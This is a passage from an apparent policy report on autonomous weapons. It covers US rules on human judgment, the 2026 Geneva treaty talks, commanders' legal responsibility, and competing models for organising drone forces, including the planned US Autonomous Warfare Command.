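A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the role of commanders' judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included the phrase in its draft of the 2027 defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over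 force. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by rewriting its own directive, but the word "appropriate" would stay as flexible as it was.

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack, foresees AI starting actions. But according to a Bloomberg News account published by NDTV, it also recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation cannot replace human thinking.

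The doctrine is a forecast and a procedural guide, so it does not by itself permit any weapon to enter service. The Pentagon says publicly that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but this statement does not specify which decisions are critical. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining targets in the future if people were confident that violence would occur only where they intended it.

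### The talks in Geneva

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and booby traps. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block one.

Pressure for a treaty grew before the convention's review conference in November 2026. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In the same month, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty within a year.

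The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The parties agreed instead that government experts would "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts can also recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

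After more than a decade of discussion, the parties have agreed to produce a text, but Russia or any other party can still block it. Talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), two years after the UN secretary-general's target date for a treaty.

The United States also opposed a quick move to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, although diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegation had sought consensus while Russia's had deliberately wasted time. Earlier, at a September meeting in Geneva, American and Russian delegates removed the draft's requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before an attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

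Britain did not join the Irish-led statement. RBC-Ukraine, which also draws on the Guardian, lists Britain among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Listing France and Germany seems inconsistent with their being among the 50 states that had asked for a negotiating mandate in October, but the accounts agree about Britain. British governments have long argued that existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is sufficient.

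British policy uses language from both sides of the debate. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a 2024 British defence publication that requires "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits set before use. Britain could therefore judge the 300 drones much as the United States would, even though British policy uses the campaigners' phrase, meaningful human control.

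The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict all others. The drones in the example attack vehicles, so they would probably fall under the restrictions, and whether they were allowed would depend on how long and over how large an area the treaty let them search. States frustrated with the CCW could negotiate elsewhere, as happened with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stronger, but it would not bind states that stayed out, and the United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions ban.

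### Command responsibility

The law already holds commanders responsible for some crimes they did not order. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, to suppress them where necessary and to report them. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have led him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and who failed to take all feasible measures within his power to prevent or repress it.

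Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes this a basis for criminal trials. Prosecutors must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that it resulted from his failure to control them properly, that he knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient. A defence minister is liable only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and if they concerned activities within his responsibility and control. The United States has not ratified either treaty, though its own military law also punishes commanders in some circumstances.

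Autonomous weapons create a problem for the rule's first requirement, that a subordinate committed a crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which a drone does not have in the legal sense. If a supervisor deliberately told the drones to attack the refugees, he would have committed a crime, and his commander could be liable for letting it happen. If a fault caused the drones to misidentify the buses as tankers, there might be no crime for which the commander could share liability. In its example of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it similarly unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for what the swarm did.

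Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for his own decision to launch. Under Additional Protocol I, it is a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack wilfully, knowing that it will cause excessive civilian deaths. This would cover a commander who sent drones down a road he knew was full of refugees. A commander who was merely careless would rarely be liable under the Rome Statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge.

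The size of a force complicates the question of what its commander knew. If errors are independent, a commander who launches ten thousand weapons with the earlier one-in-a-hundred error rate can be almost certain that some will go wrong, but he can't know which. Artillery commanders also know that some shells will miss, and the law doesn't treat every miss as a crime. A court would have to decide whether the expected civilian harm was excessive and whether the commander had taken feasible precautions. A known error rate could therefore be important evidence against him, and he would be harder to convict if his staff had never measured it.

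A commander's distance from his forces can also help his defence. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court voted three to two to acquit Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of responsibility for crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial court had not properly considered the limits on what he could do as a remote commander. An officer who lost contact with 300 drones could make a similar argument, but he chose weapons able to continue without him and decided how long they were allowed to do so.

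### Sparrow's argument and the replies

The philosopher Robert Sparrow presented the moral version of this problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He started from the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, then considered three candidates.

Programmers may not be to blame when the weapon attacks the wrong target, because they might have warned users of that risk and could not predict the choices of a truly autonomous machine. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander who ordered its use for a decision the machine made. The machine cannot properly be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are not responsible enough to bear the blame. He concluded that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

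Sparrow had in mind machines with far more independence than a drone that looks for tankers. For simpler weapons, the obvious reply is that responsibility begins when someone activates them. The lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a lack of control over a particular attack does not mean that no human is responsible for it. Someone decided to use the weapon in that place and at that time. If the weapon could not tell tankers from buses and the commander knew that buses used the road, he was wrong to use it there, even before any drone chose a target.

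This reply is weaker when the weapon has a hidden fault. The officer who activates it may have read the manual, checked the road and relied on tests that three senior officials accepted. Blaming him for activating it would make him a scapegoat for decisions taken years earlier.

Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), holds developers responsible for faults they should have found, senior commanders for the rules they set, and officers in the field for how they use the weapons. This division suits a large autonomous force because decisions about settings and shared software affect thousands of attacks. However, when many people share responsibility, each can blame the others. A state can reduce this risk by naming, before launch, the officer responsible for each permission and the official responsible for each software version.

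In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question whether someone must be to blame for every accidental death. Engineers build bridges to an agreed level of safety, and if a bridge fails despite meeting it, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Regulators could similarly set a tolerable error rate for weapons. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians in a war zone did not agree to the risk and have no part in setting the rate.

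Responsibility can also rest with the state. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual had criminal intent. Victims would not have to identify a programmer or officer who was at fault, and governments would have a financial reason to test their weapons well.

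The Vincennes case shows that responsibility can be incomplete even when people make every decision. No American officer faced criminal punishment for the deaths on Iran Air Flight 655, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Sparrow could fairly answer that compensation does not assign blame. The compensation also came eight years after the deaths, through a settlement between governments. Foreign victims usually cannot sue a state in its own courts over its conduct in battle, so Crootof's proposal would need a treaty or national laws under which governments agreed to pay.

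## A separate service, a joint command or autonomous units in every service

A state can create a separate service for unmanned and autonomous systems, put them under a joint command that draws on the existing services, or let every service form its own units. The choice affects who trains the supervisors, who buys the software and who orders launches, which investigators would need to know after an unlawful attack.

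### Four jobs and who does them

The models differ in who recruits and trains people, who buys equipment, who uses the units in war, and who writes doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight.

| Job | Separate service | Joint command | Units in every service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit and train | The new service | Existing services recruit people and teach the basics, and the command adds specialist training | Each service |
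| Buy | The new service | The command buys specialised systems, and the services buy the rest | Each service |
| Employ in war | An operational commander, or the new service itself | The command itself, or a regional commander who borrows its units | The commander of the brigade, ship or air wing that owns them |
| Write doctrine | The new service | The command, with advice from the services | Each service |

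Real organisations mix these forms. If the United States had a separate drone service, combatant commanders would employ its units, as they do the Navy's ships. Ukraine's drone branch both prepares units and directs many of their operations.

A specialist corps inside one service still belongs in the last column. In June 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have created a Drone Corps as a "basic branch" of the Army, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a career field such as infantry, aviation or military intelligence. Drone specialists would have gained their own careers and a sponsor, but the Army would have kept the budget and the command. Congress left the corps out of the final law.

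### The case for a separate service

Supporters of a separate service start from the premise that drone warfare is a specialised skill. Neil Hollenbeck, a US Army officer, accepts this in *How to Transform the Army for Drone Warfare*, although he opposes a Drone Corps. A soldier of any trade can learn to fly a simple drone, but a crew needs long practice as a team to approach the front unseen, get through enemy jamming and time its attack with other crews.

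If software flies the aircraft, a force depends less on pilots and more on the engineers who adapt the software and the officers who set its limits. A state could put these scarce engineers and officers in one office that works for every service, while each service keeps its own weapons.

The case for a separate service also assumes that drones need their own budget. Inside an older service, they compete for funds with tanks, ships and crewed aircraft, and the officers who decide have usually spent their careers with that older equipment. A separate budget would protect drones from this competition, but it would also protect bad drone projects, because nobody in the new service would gain from admitting that a gun could do the job better.

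The premise with the most historical support is that older branches use a new weapon only to help with what they already do. Hollenbeck notes that between the world wars the American infantry and cavalry each developed tanks for its own purposes. An opinion article in Breaking Defense makes the same argument for a drone corps, noting that tanks supporting infantry could advance only at walking pace. An artillery officer today might likewise see a drone as a way to correct gunfire and have no reason to plan an operation that machines carry out alone.

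This is a good argument for protecting experiments, but a state can protect them without creating a new service. Hollenbeck proposes a deployable drone formation under an existing division or corps. His model is the 11th Air Assault Division, which tested helicopter tactics in the 1960s and then went to Vietnam as the 1st Cavalry Division.

### The case for units in every service

Advocates of integration reply that every unit will need these systems. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, expected drones in "every formation at every echelon", DroneDJ reported. C4ISRNET's *Drone corps proposal would disrupt US Army plans, says undersecretary* (2024) reports that Gabe Camarillo, the Army's undersecretary, opposed the Drone Corps for a similar reason. If every platoon needs drones, a separate service must either send a detachment to every platoon or let other services keep drones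 of their own.

The second premise is that the troops who depend on a weapon should control when it arrives. If a company under attack has to ask another service for drones, and the request passes through six headquarters that each take two minutes, the drones leave 12 minutes later, when the attack may be over. This delay comes from a second chain of command, which a separate service need not create. The service could train drone units and then attach them to a brigade, whose commander would give the orders.

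Putting autonomous units in every service tends to produce duplicate systems. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a CSIS article, reports that American services are building competing orchestration software, even though in March the Pentagon chose one program, the Maven Smart System, as the core of its joint command network. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, warned the Navy and Marine Corps against building "two versions of the same autonomous future". The Marine Corps commandant agreed and said that neither industry nor the budget could support two versions. Both men wanted common requirements and standards, and neither proposed a new service.

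### The joint command as a compromise

A joint command can develop and buy some systems centrally while the services still supply the people. The Pentagon put its autonomous warfare group under Special Operations Command because that command could move quickly, work across the services and buy flexibly, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

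Some supporters see such a command as temporary. A Senate committee staffer, quoted by Defense One (2026), expected the planned American command to pass the work of raising unmanned forces to the services "sometime in the future". Hollenbeck describes the British Army's Machine Gun Corps as a precedent. The army created it during the First World War, after existing units had failed to work out how to use machine guns at scale. The corps improved tactics and trained specialists, and the army disbanded it in the early 1920s once the knowledge had spread.

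Critics doubt that a joint command would give up its work so readily. *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, published by Common Dreams, predicts that it would duplicate existing functions and press for bigger budgets and a wider mission. The Machine Gun Corps is weak evidence that a command would close in ordinary times, because the corps closed while the British Army was shrinking after a war. Legislators who want a temporary command could write an end date into the law.

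South Korea tried a joint command for drones and then decided against it. It created the Drone Operations Command in September 2023, the year after North Korean drones flew into the airspace around Seoul. Critics complained that the command overlapped with front-line units and caused problems with airspace control, according to Hwang (2026) in *Drone command should disband*. In June 2026 the Defence Ministry announced that the command's units would go to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Its headquarters would stop directing combat units and instead work on combat development and help with purchasing, according to Jeon (2026) in *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*.

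The reversal is weaker evidence against joint commands than it first appears. Prosecutors allege that President Yoon Suk Yeol used the command to fly drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and justify martial law. The committee's task was to examine units linked to martial law, so it might have recommended disbanding the command even if the command had worked well. Yang (2026), in *South Korea's Drone Security*, adds that the controversy over cross-border flights slowed drone innovation in the armed forces.

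### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

Congressional officials named Ukraine and Russia as influences on the American plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Yet both countries chose a separate branch while keeping drone units in their other forces.

President Zelenskyy ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, and the branch began officially on 11 June that year, as Savage reported in *Ukraine conflict*. It covers air, sea and ground systems. *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news service ArmyInform, counts the branch's anniversary from June 2025, when Major Robert Brovdi took command and the branch merged with the Drone Line, a group of strong drone regiments and brigades, in a single Grouping. Most of the published results are also counted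 from that month.

The branch had 2.2 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel in January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit, $20 billion in damage* (2026), and 3 per cent by June. Ground brigades still have their own drone units, and Hollenbeck thought the new branch was unlikely to take them over.

For its first year, the Grouping claims 1.65 million missions, more than 350,000 targets, nearly $40 billion in damage and more than 100,000 Russians killed or wounded. Brovdi says that Delta, the military's software, holds evidence for each mission (Ukrainian News, *Unmanned Systems Forces destroy over 100,000 russian soldiers over year*, 2026). But *One Year After Creation of Unmanned Systems Forces* (razomua.media) points out that nobody outside the Ukrainian state has verified the counting method. Brovdi also has an interest in reporting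 large numbers. In August he said his forces could hit seven times as many military targets in Crimea if allies' money came faster (PBS News, *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*, 2026).

Brovdi reported that the branch's share of all targets hit by Ukrainian forces rose from 21.22 per cent in May 2025 to 36.3 per cent in July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. The branch merged with the Drone Line between those months, so some of the increase may come from counting the same units under a new heading.

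ArmyInform also reports that drones caused over 33,000 Russian casualties a month in March and April 2026. The Grouping's 100,000 in a year averages about 8,300 a month. If the larger figure covers all Ukrainian drone units, as the gap suggests, the branch caused roughly a quarter of these casualties and units outside it caused the rest. The comparison is rough because it sets a yearly average against figures for two months.

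Even an accurate figure for a separate service's share of hits would not show that separation makes crews more effective. When Ukraine enlarged the Drone Line units, they took many of the best pilots and teams from ground brigades, which weakened those brigades for a time, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Suppose an army has 100 drone crews, of which the best 20 hit ten targets a month each and the other 80 hit five. If the best 20 move to a new service, that service has a fifth of the crews and makes a third of the hits, but the combined total is still 600 hits a month. Ukraine's points scheme then widens the gap between units, because successful units earn more equipment.

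A better argument for the branch is that it can plan a campaign that no single brigade would have reason to attempt. According to ArmyInform, medium-range drones destroy radars and air defences, and long-range drones then fly through the gaps to refineries and factories up to 2,000 km away. A Deep Strike Centre has coordinated these attacks since December 2025. But Ukraine's security service, which is not part of the drone branch, planned Operation Spiderweb, so a separate branch is only one way to organise such attacks.

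### Russia's branch and the Rubicon centre

Russia is building a separate branch for unmanned systems while also placing unmanned units inside its existing forces. It announced plans for the branch, the Unmanned Systems Troops, in December 2024 and had established it by November 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025). The branch's units fight under a common plan with other branches. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* concludes that Moscow wanted to centralise control, absorb units that had sprung up during the war and standardise tactics. The same reform should produce around 190 unmanned systems battalions, most of them inside the Ground Forces, Airborne Forces and Naval Infantry.

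Estimates of the size of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces come largely from Ukrainian officials. The branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to reach 165,000 by the end of 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief put it at 101,000 in April 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Russia is missing its monthly recruitment targets and may have to transfer more soldiers from other units.

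Russia's Rubicon centre, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov founded in August 2024, combines research, purchasing, training and combat in one organisation. It gets drones directly from manufacturers, tells the manufacturers what to change, and trains crews from ordinary units. In April 2025, six of its eight combat detachments served under the commanders of Russia's six groups of forces, so Rubicon prepared the detachments and those commanders decided where they fought.

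Rubicon detachments helped Russia retake the Ukrainian-held part of Kursk region in 2025. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka could no longer supply their forward positions, and for that reason attributed some Russian advances to Rubicon. None of this produced a breakthrough. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Russia's drone reforms as a whole did not produce one in 2025 either.

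Growth has since weakened Rubicon's main advantage, its freedom to select people. It lowered its standards to grow from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later. Like Ukraine's Drone Line, it takes crews from ordinary regiments and brigades. It also competes for talent with another elite formation, the 50th Unmanned Systems Brigade. When Rubicon's commander moved to that brigade, about 600 people went with him. A small central body can be selective without doing much harm elsewhere, but one large enough to cover a whole front has to take people that the front-line brigades need.

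### How far China's services absorb drones

China has not created a separate service for unmanned systems. *The Human and Organizational Dimensions of the PLA's Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems*, written soon after the 2015 and 2016 reforms, found drones in all four services of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and a career track for their operators. FlightGlobal describes a more recent report by the China Aerospace Studies Institute that also found every service investing in drones. Specialist units may develop within the existing services. Wang's *China's military will need structural change to fend off drone threats* reports that three analysts writing in the military's newspaper thought dedicated counter-drone units highly likely.

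Outsiders can see China's drone purchases more easily than how well its forces have integrated them. CNA's *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping called for faster drone research and training in 2020, and that a parade in September 2025 displayed some of the newest systems. A parade does not show whether a brigade commander can call on a naval drone for a search. The China Aerospace Studies Institute warns against assuming that integration keeps pace with technology.

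ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that around 60 per cent of the senior officials Xi has purged were operational commanders, the people most likely to apply lessons from foreign wars. The purges make it risky for their successors to depart from existing policy, and none of the three models would remove that risk. A new service would also need officers willing to take it.

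China tried merging specialised forces at the end of 2015, when it created the Strategic Support Force to bring space, cyber and information units under one commander. The space and network departments still had overlapping functions and worked separately, according to Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025). The Diplomat's *How China Integrated the PLA's Aerospace-Related Forces* (2025) adds that the head of the space department, a major general, ranked too low to coordinate space matters across the services. Beijing dissolved the force in April 2024 and divided it into three.

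Opponents of a separate drone service can cite this as evidence that a new headquarters does not make its parts cooperate. Supporters can reply that Beijing tried to fix the problem by giving the space department more independence and higher status. Both readings fit the facts, though they have little to do with drones.

### What earlier reorganisations show

The US Army assembled an Experimental Mechanized Force in Maryland in the summer of 1928 and broke it up after about three months. It formed another in 1930, then dissolved it and told each branch to mechanise itself. A 1920 law had placed tanks under the infantry, as O'Donnell (2025) explains in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization*. Advocates of a separate service can fairly cite this as an example of older branches limiting a new weapon.

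But the force of 1928 had little money and slow tanks left over from the First World War. A separate tank service with the same vehicles might have failed as well. Tanks needed a strong sponsor, but they did not need their own service. Germany's successful armoured divisions combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers, all from the army. When the United States created its Armored Force in 1940, General George Marshall put it under a serving corps commander.

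Air forces provide the main precedent for full independence. Army leaders of the 1930s treated the American Air Corps as a junior branch, and General Douglas MacArthur opposed its supporters in Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Air Corps*. But although the Air Corps' funds fell every year from 1931 to 1934, during the Depression, they rose every year from 1935 to 1939, when it was still part of the Army. The US Air Force became independent only in 1947.

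Independence also had drawbacks. Hollenbeck argues that American airmen came to believe they could win wars alone, and that poor cooperation with ground troops troubled the Army throughout the Second World War, though cooperation had improved by the summer of 1944, when American pilots were riding in leading tanks in France to direct air strikes by radio. Britain is a clearer example. The Royal Air Force, formed in 1918, built the air defence system that won the Battle of Britain. But it also ran the navy's carrier aircraft for most of the interwar period, and they fell behind those of the United States and Japan. The government returned them to the navy shortly before the war. A separate drone service might similarly excel at long-range strikes and neglect the dull work of guarding infantry positions.

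US Special Operations Command is the best precedent for a joint command. Congress created it after units from different services worked together badly in the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The services recruit its people, but it buys its own specialised equipment. However, its units are small and carefully selected, so its success is weak evidence that a joint command could manage tens of thousands of cheap weapons.

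Cyber Command shows the risk of depending on the services for people. Each service recruits and trains cyber troops in its own way and can later move them to other work. The command has had persistent trouble getting enough skilled people, and some members of Congress want a separate cyber force. Space, by contrast, has had its own service since 2019, when the Space Force brought together people and budgets that had mostly belonged to the Air Force. The Space Force trains and equips units, and Space Command uses them in operations. This arrangement has not been tested against an equal opponent in space.

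These cases show how each model can fail, but not how likely it is to fail with autonomous weapons, because the cases are few and technology, money and leadership changed along with the organisation. The US Army made opposite mistakes with tanks and aircraft in the same decades, so either side of the debate can find an example to support it. Interwar armies also had twenty years of peace to correct their mistakes, whereas drone warfare went through four generations of tactics and technology in the first two years after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to an estimate cited by Hollenbeck.

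### A technology, a domain or a mission

The American services mostly correspond to the domains of land, sea, air and space. Breaking Defense (2024) notes that a service for uncrewed systems would depart from this structure. Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command* objects that no combatant command exists to manage a type of hardware, and that there is no "Artillery Command".

A lasting force can be organized around a weapon, so the objection is too sweeping if it means otherwise. Russia has had separate Strategic Rocket Forces since 1959, and China's Rocket Force is a full service. But both have a distinct mission because they hold long-range missiles, many of them nuclear, under close central control. The machine gun corps had no such mission because every infantry unit needed machine guns.

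Autonomous weapons, like machine guns, are already used by more than one service. Under the American definition, a Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system. A service that owned every autonomous weapon would have to take the batteries from the Army and the cruisers from the Navy. A service limited to unmanned systems would be easier to define, but its boundary will also shift as armies remove the crews from more vehicles.

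A new force's responsibilities are more stable if they are defined by a mission rather than by a type of weapon. A government could, for example, make the force responsible for long-range attacks with cheap drones, or for defending cities against such attacks, and leave other autonomous weapons with the units that use them. If crewed aircraft or a new kind of missile later did the job better, the force could adopt them without losing its purpose.

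## The planned United States Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), a new headquarters defined by its technology, to help every service adopt unmanned and autonomous systems on a large scale. A four-star officer would lead it, as with other combatant commands, and Hegseth wants it to exist by 1 October 2027. This is the most detailed public plan for a joint command of this kind, but so far it consists mainly of speeches, memoranda and one powerful purchasing office.

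### From Replicator to a four-star command

The plan grew out of Replicator, which the Biden administration announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, came under Special Operations Command. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), the group's director told a Senate committee in March that having operators and engineers work side by side had shortened development times, but he gave no figures.

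Marks also pointed to Russia's Rubicon centre as a "fundamentally new command structure" for fielding autonomous weapons quickly. Most of Rubicon's combat detachments, however, fought under regional commanders. Rubicon is therefore better evidence for a central body that prepares units than for one that commands them in battle.

A regional command acted first. In April, General Francis Donovan, who heads American military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, ordered the creation of an autonomous warfare command inside his own headquarters (SOUTHCOM, 2026). The new command is to use unmanned and autonomous systems against drug cartels and after natural disasters. Donovan planned to get expertise and equipment from the military services and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, so he would use systems that others had developed.

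Eight days later, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. A sub-unified command is a permanent joint headquarters that a combatant commander can create within their command with the secretary's approval. Inside Government Contracts cites US Forces Korea, which runs operations on the peninsula under Indo-Pacific Command. The Pentagon would not confirm whether Hegseth meant Donovan's new command. Two months later, Hegseth created the purchasing office instead.

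In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already voted 18 to 9 for a 2027 defence bill with a more ambitious proposal, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in section 917. A four-star general would lead it, Novelly reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). It would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. But Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* notes that section 917 would permit the Pentagon to create the command but not require it to. The Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes the interests of the Air Force and Space Force, objected that it "would greatly complicate the development, acquisition and operational use" of unmanned systems.

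Hegseth's September announcement adopted much of the Senate committee's idea. According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), which draws on the Pentagon's release, AUTOWARCOM would be a functional combatant command, not a regional one. Its commander would rank alongside Donovan and the other combatant commanders, whereas the head of a sub-unified command would have reported to one of them.

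### How the parts fit together

The portfolio manager for unmanned systems, a post that Hegseth created on 29 June, already holds many of the powers over equipment that the plan relies on. Hegseth set out these powers in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), issued by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The powers cover drones weighing up to about 600 kg, ground robots, most unmanned vessels, counter-drone weapons and the software that coordinates swarms. The manager decides whether a programme may move to its next stage, sets technical standards, and can direct changes to the services' budget proposals and, as far as the law allows, halt the fielding of a system.

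Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to turn this office and the Pentagon's other drone organisations into a command. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies. His deputy is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. The two also run the portfolio manager's office. They report to Hegseth for Project Agincourt, but under the June memorandum the portfolio manager reports to Hegseth's deputy, Stephen Feinberg. The separate reporting lines matter if the two jobs conflict, for instance if buying drones quickly for today's units takes money from preparations for the command.

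The other parts would divide the work of getting a weapon into use. If a company offered a new ground robot, the Defense Innovation Unit would be the company's first contact, and the portfolio manager's office would oversee development and early tests. A Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare would then handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Army would sign the contract and pay for most of the robots.

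Each service would also set up a component command, the headquarters through which it supplies forces to a joint command, as Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Army has published the most detail. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, a single purchasing executive for autonomy, and autonomous units for armour, aviation, artillery, engineers and supply.

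The United States would therefore have both a joint command and autonomous units in every service. This could work well, because the joint command could set standards while units learn to use the weapons. The timetable makes this harder, because the Army will have settled much of the design of its first units before the joint headquarters is ready to influence it. Telle wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems in service by the 2028 fiscal year, which begins on 1 October 2027, the target date for AUTOWARCOM.

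### Will operational units decide what is bought?

Hegseth calls the new way of buying "warfighting acquisition". He told troops at Quantico that it would move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units and combatant commands, Military Times reported. In an October letter to industry, West and Strasiser said competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon bought in quantity and which it dropped, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They expected the Pacific and Europe to need different weapons and wanted each theatre to build its own mix. They called operational units "incubators" for the new systems, according to the Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

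The June memorandum, by contrast, gives the portfolio manager control over the online markets in which units choose equipment, and no service may open a new one without the manager's approval. The manager also decides when a system is ready for mass production. Most of the money and contracts, however, stay with the services.

These arrangements are compatible if "deciding" means choosing from a list. For example, if the portfolio manager approves five drones and the Army gives a brigade $10 million to spend on them, the brigade decides only how many of each to buy. Frontline troops would have more influence than under ordinary purchasing, but considerably less than the speech at Quantico suggested.

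Some central control is also needed to make the evidence reliable. Suppose a brigade tries two drones 20 times each, and one hits 12 targets while the other hits nine. If the drones were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 43 per cent of the time. If ten brigades got the same result, for a total of 120 hits against 90, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. But to combine their results, someone would have to make the brigades run comparable trials and record them in the same way.

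Good evidence from one theatre may not apply in another. A drone that tracks smugglers' boats well in the Caribbean might be useless in the Taiwan Strait, where China could jam its communications. Units also have more reason to record a weapon's hits than the times it correctly did not attack. If the published criteria reward hits and low cost, companies will improve those first. The October letter gave no date for the start of operational testing, so the Pentagon still has time to add measures of restraint, such as how often a weapon stops at its boundary or holds fire when civilians appear.

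### What the president can create alone

Title 10, section 161 of the US Code gives the president the power to create a combatant command. Donald Trump used this power to re-establish Space Command in 2019. However, he needs the Senate's consent to install AUTOWARCOM's four-star commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require a new law. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon would seek the necessary legislation from Congress.

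A later article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), describes creating a combatant command as itself requiring statutory authorisation. This conflicts with Greenberg Traurig's reading of section 161. The example of Space Command supports the law firm's reading, at least for a headquarters without special powers.

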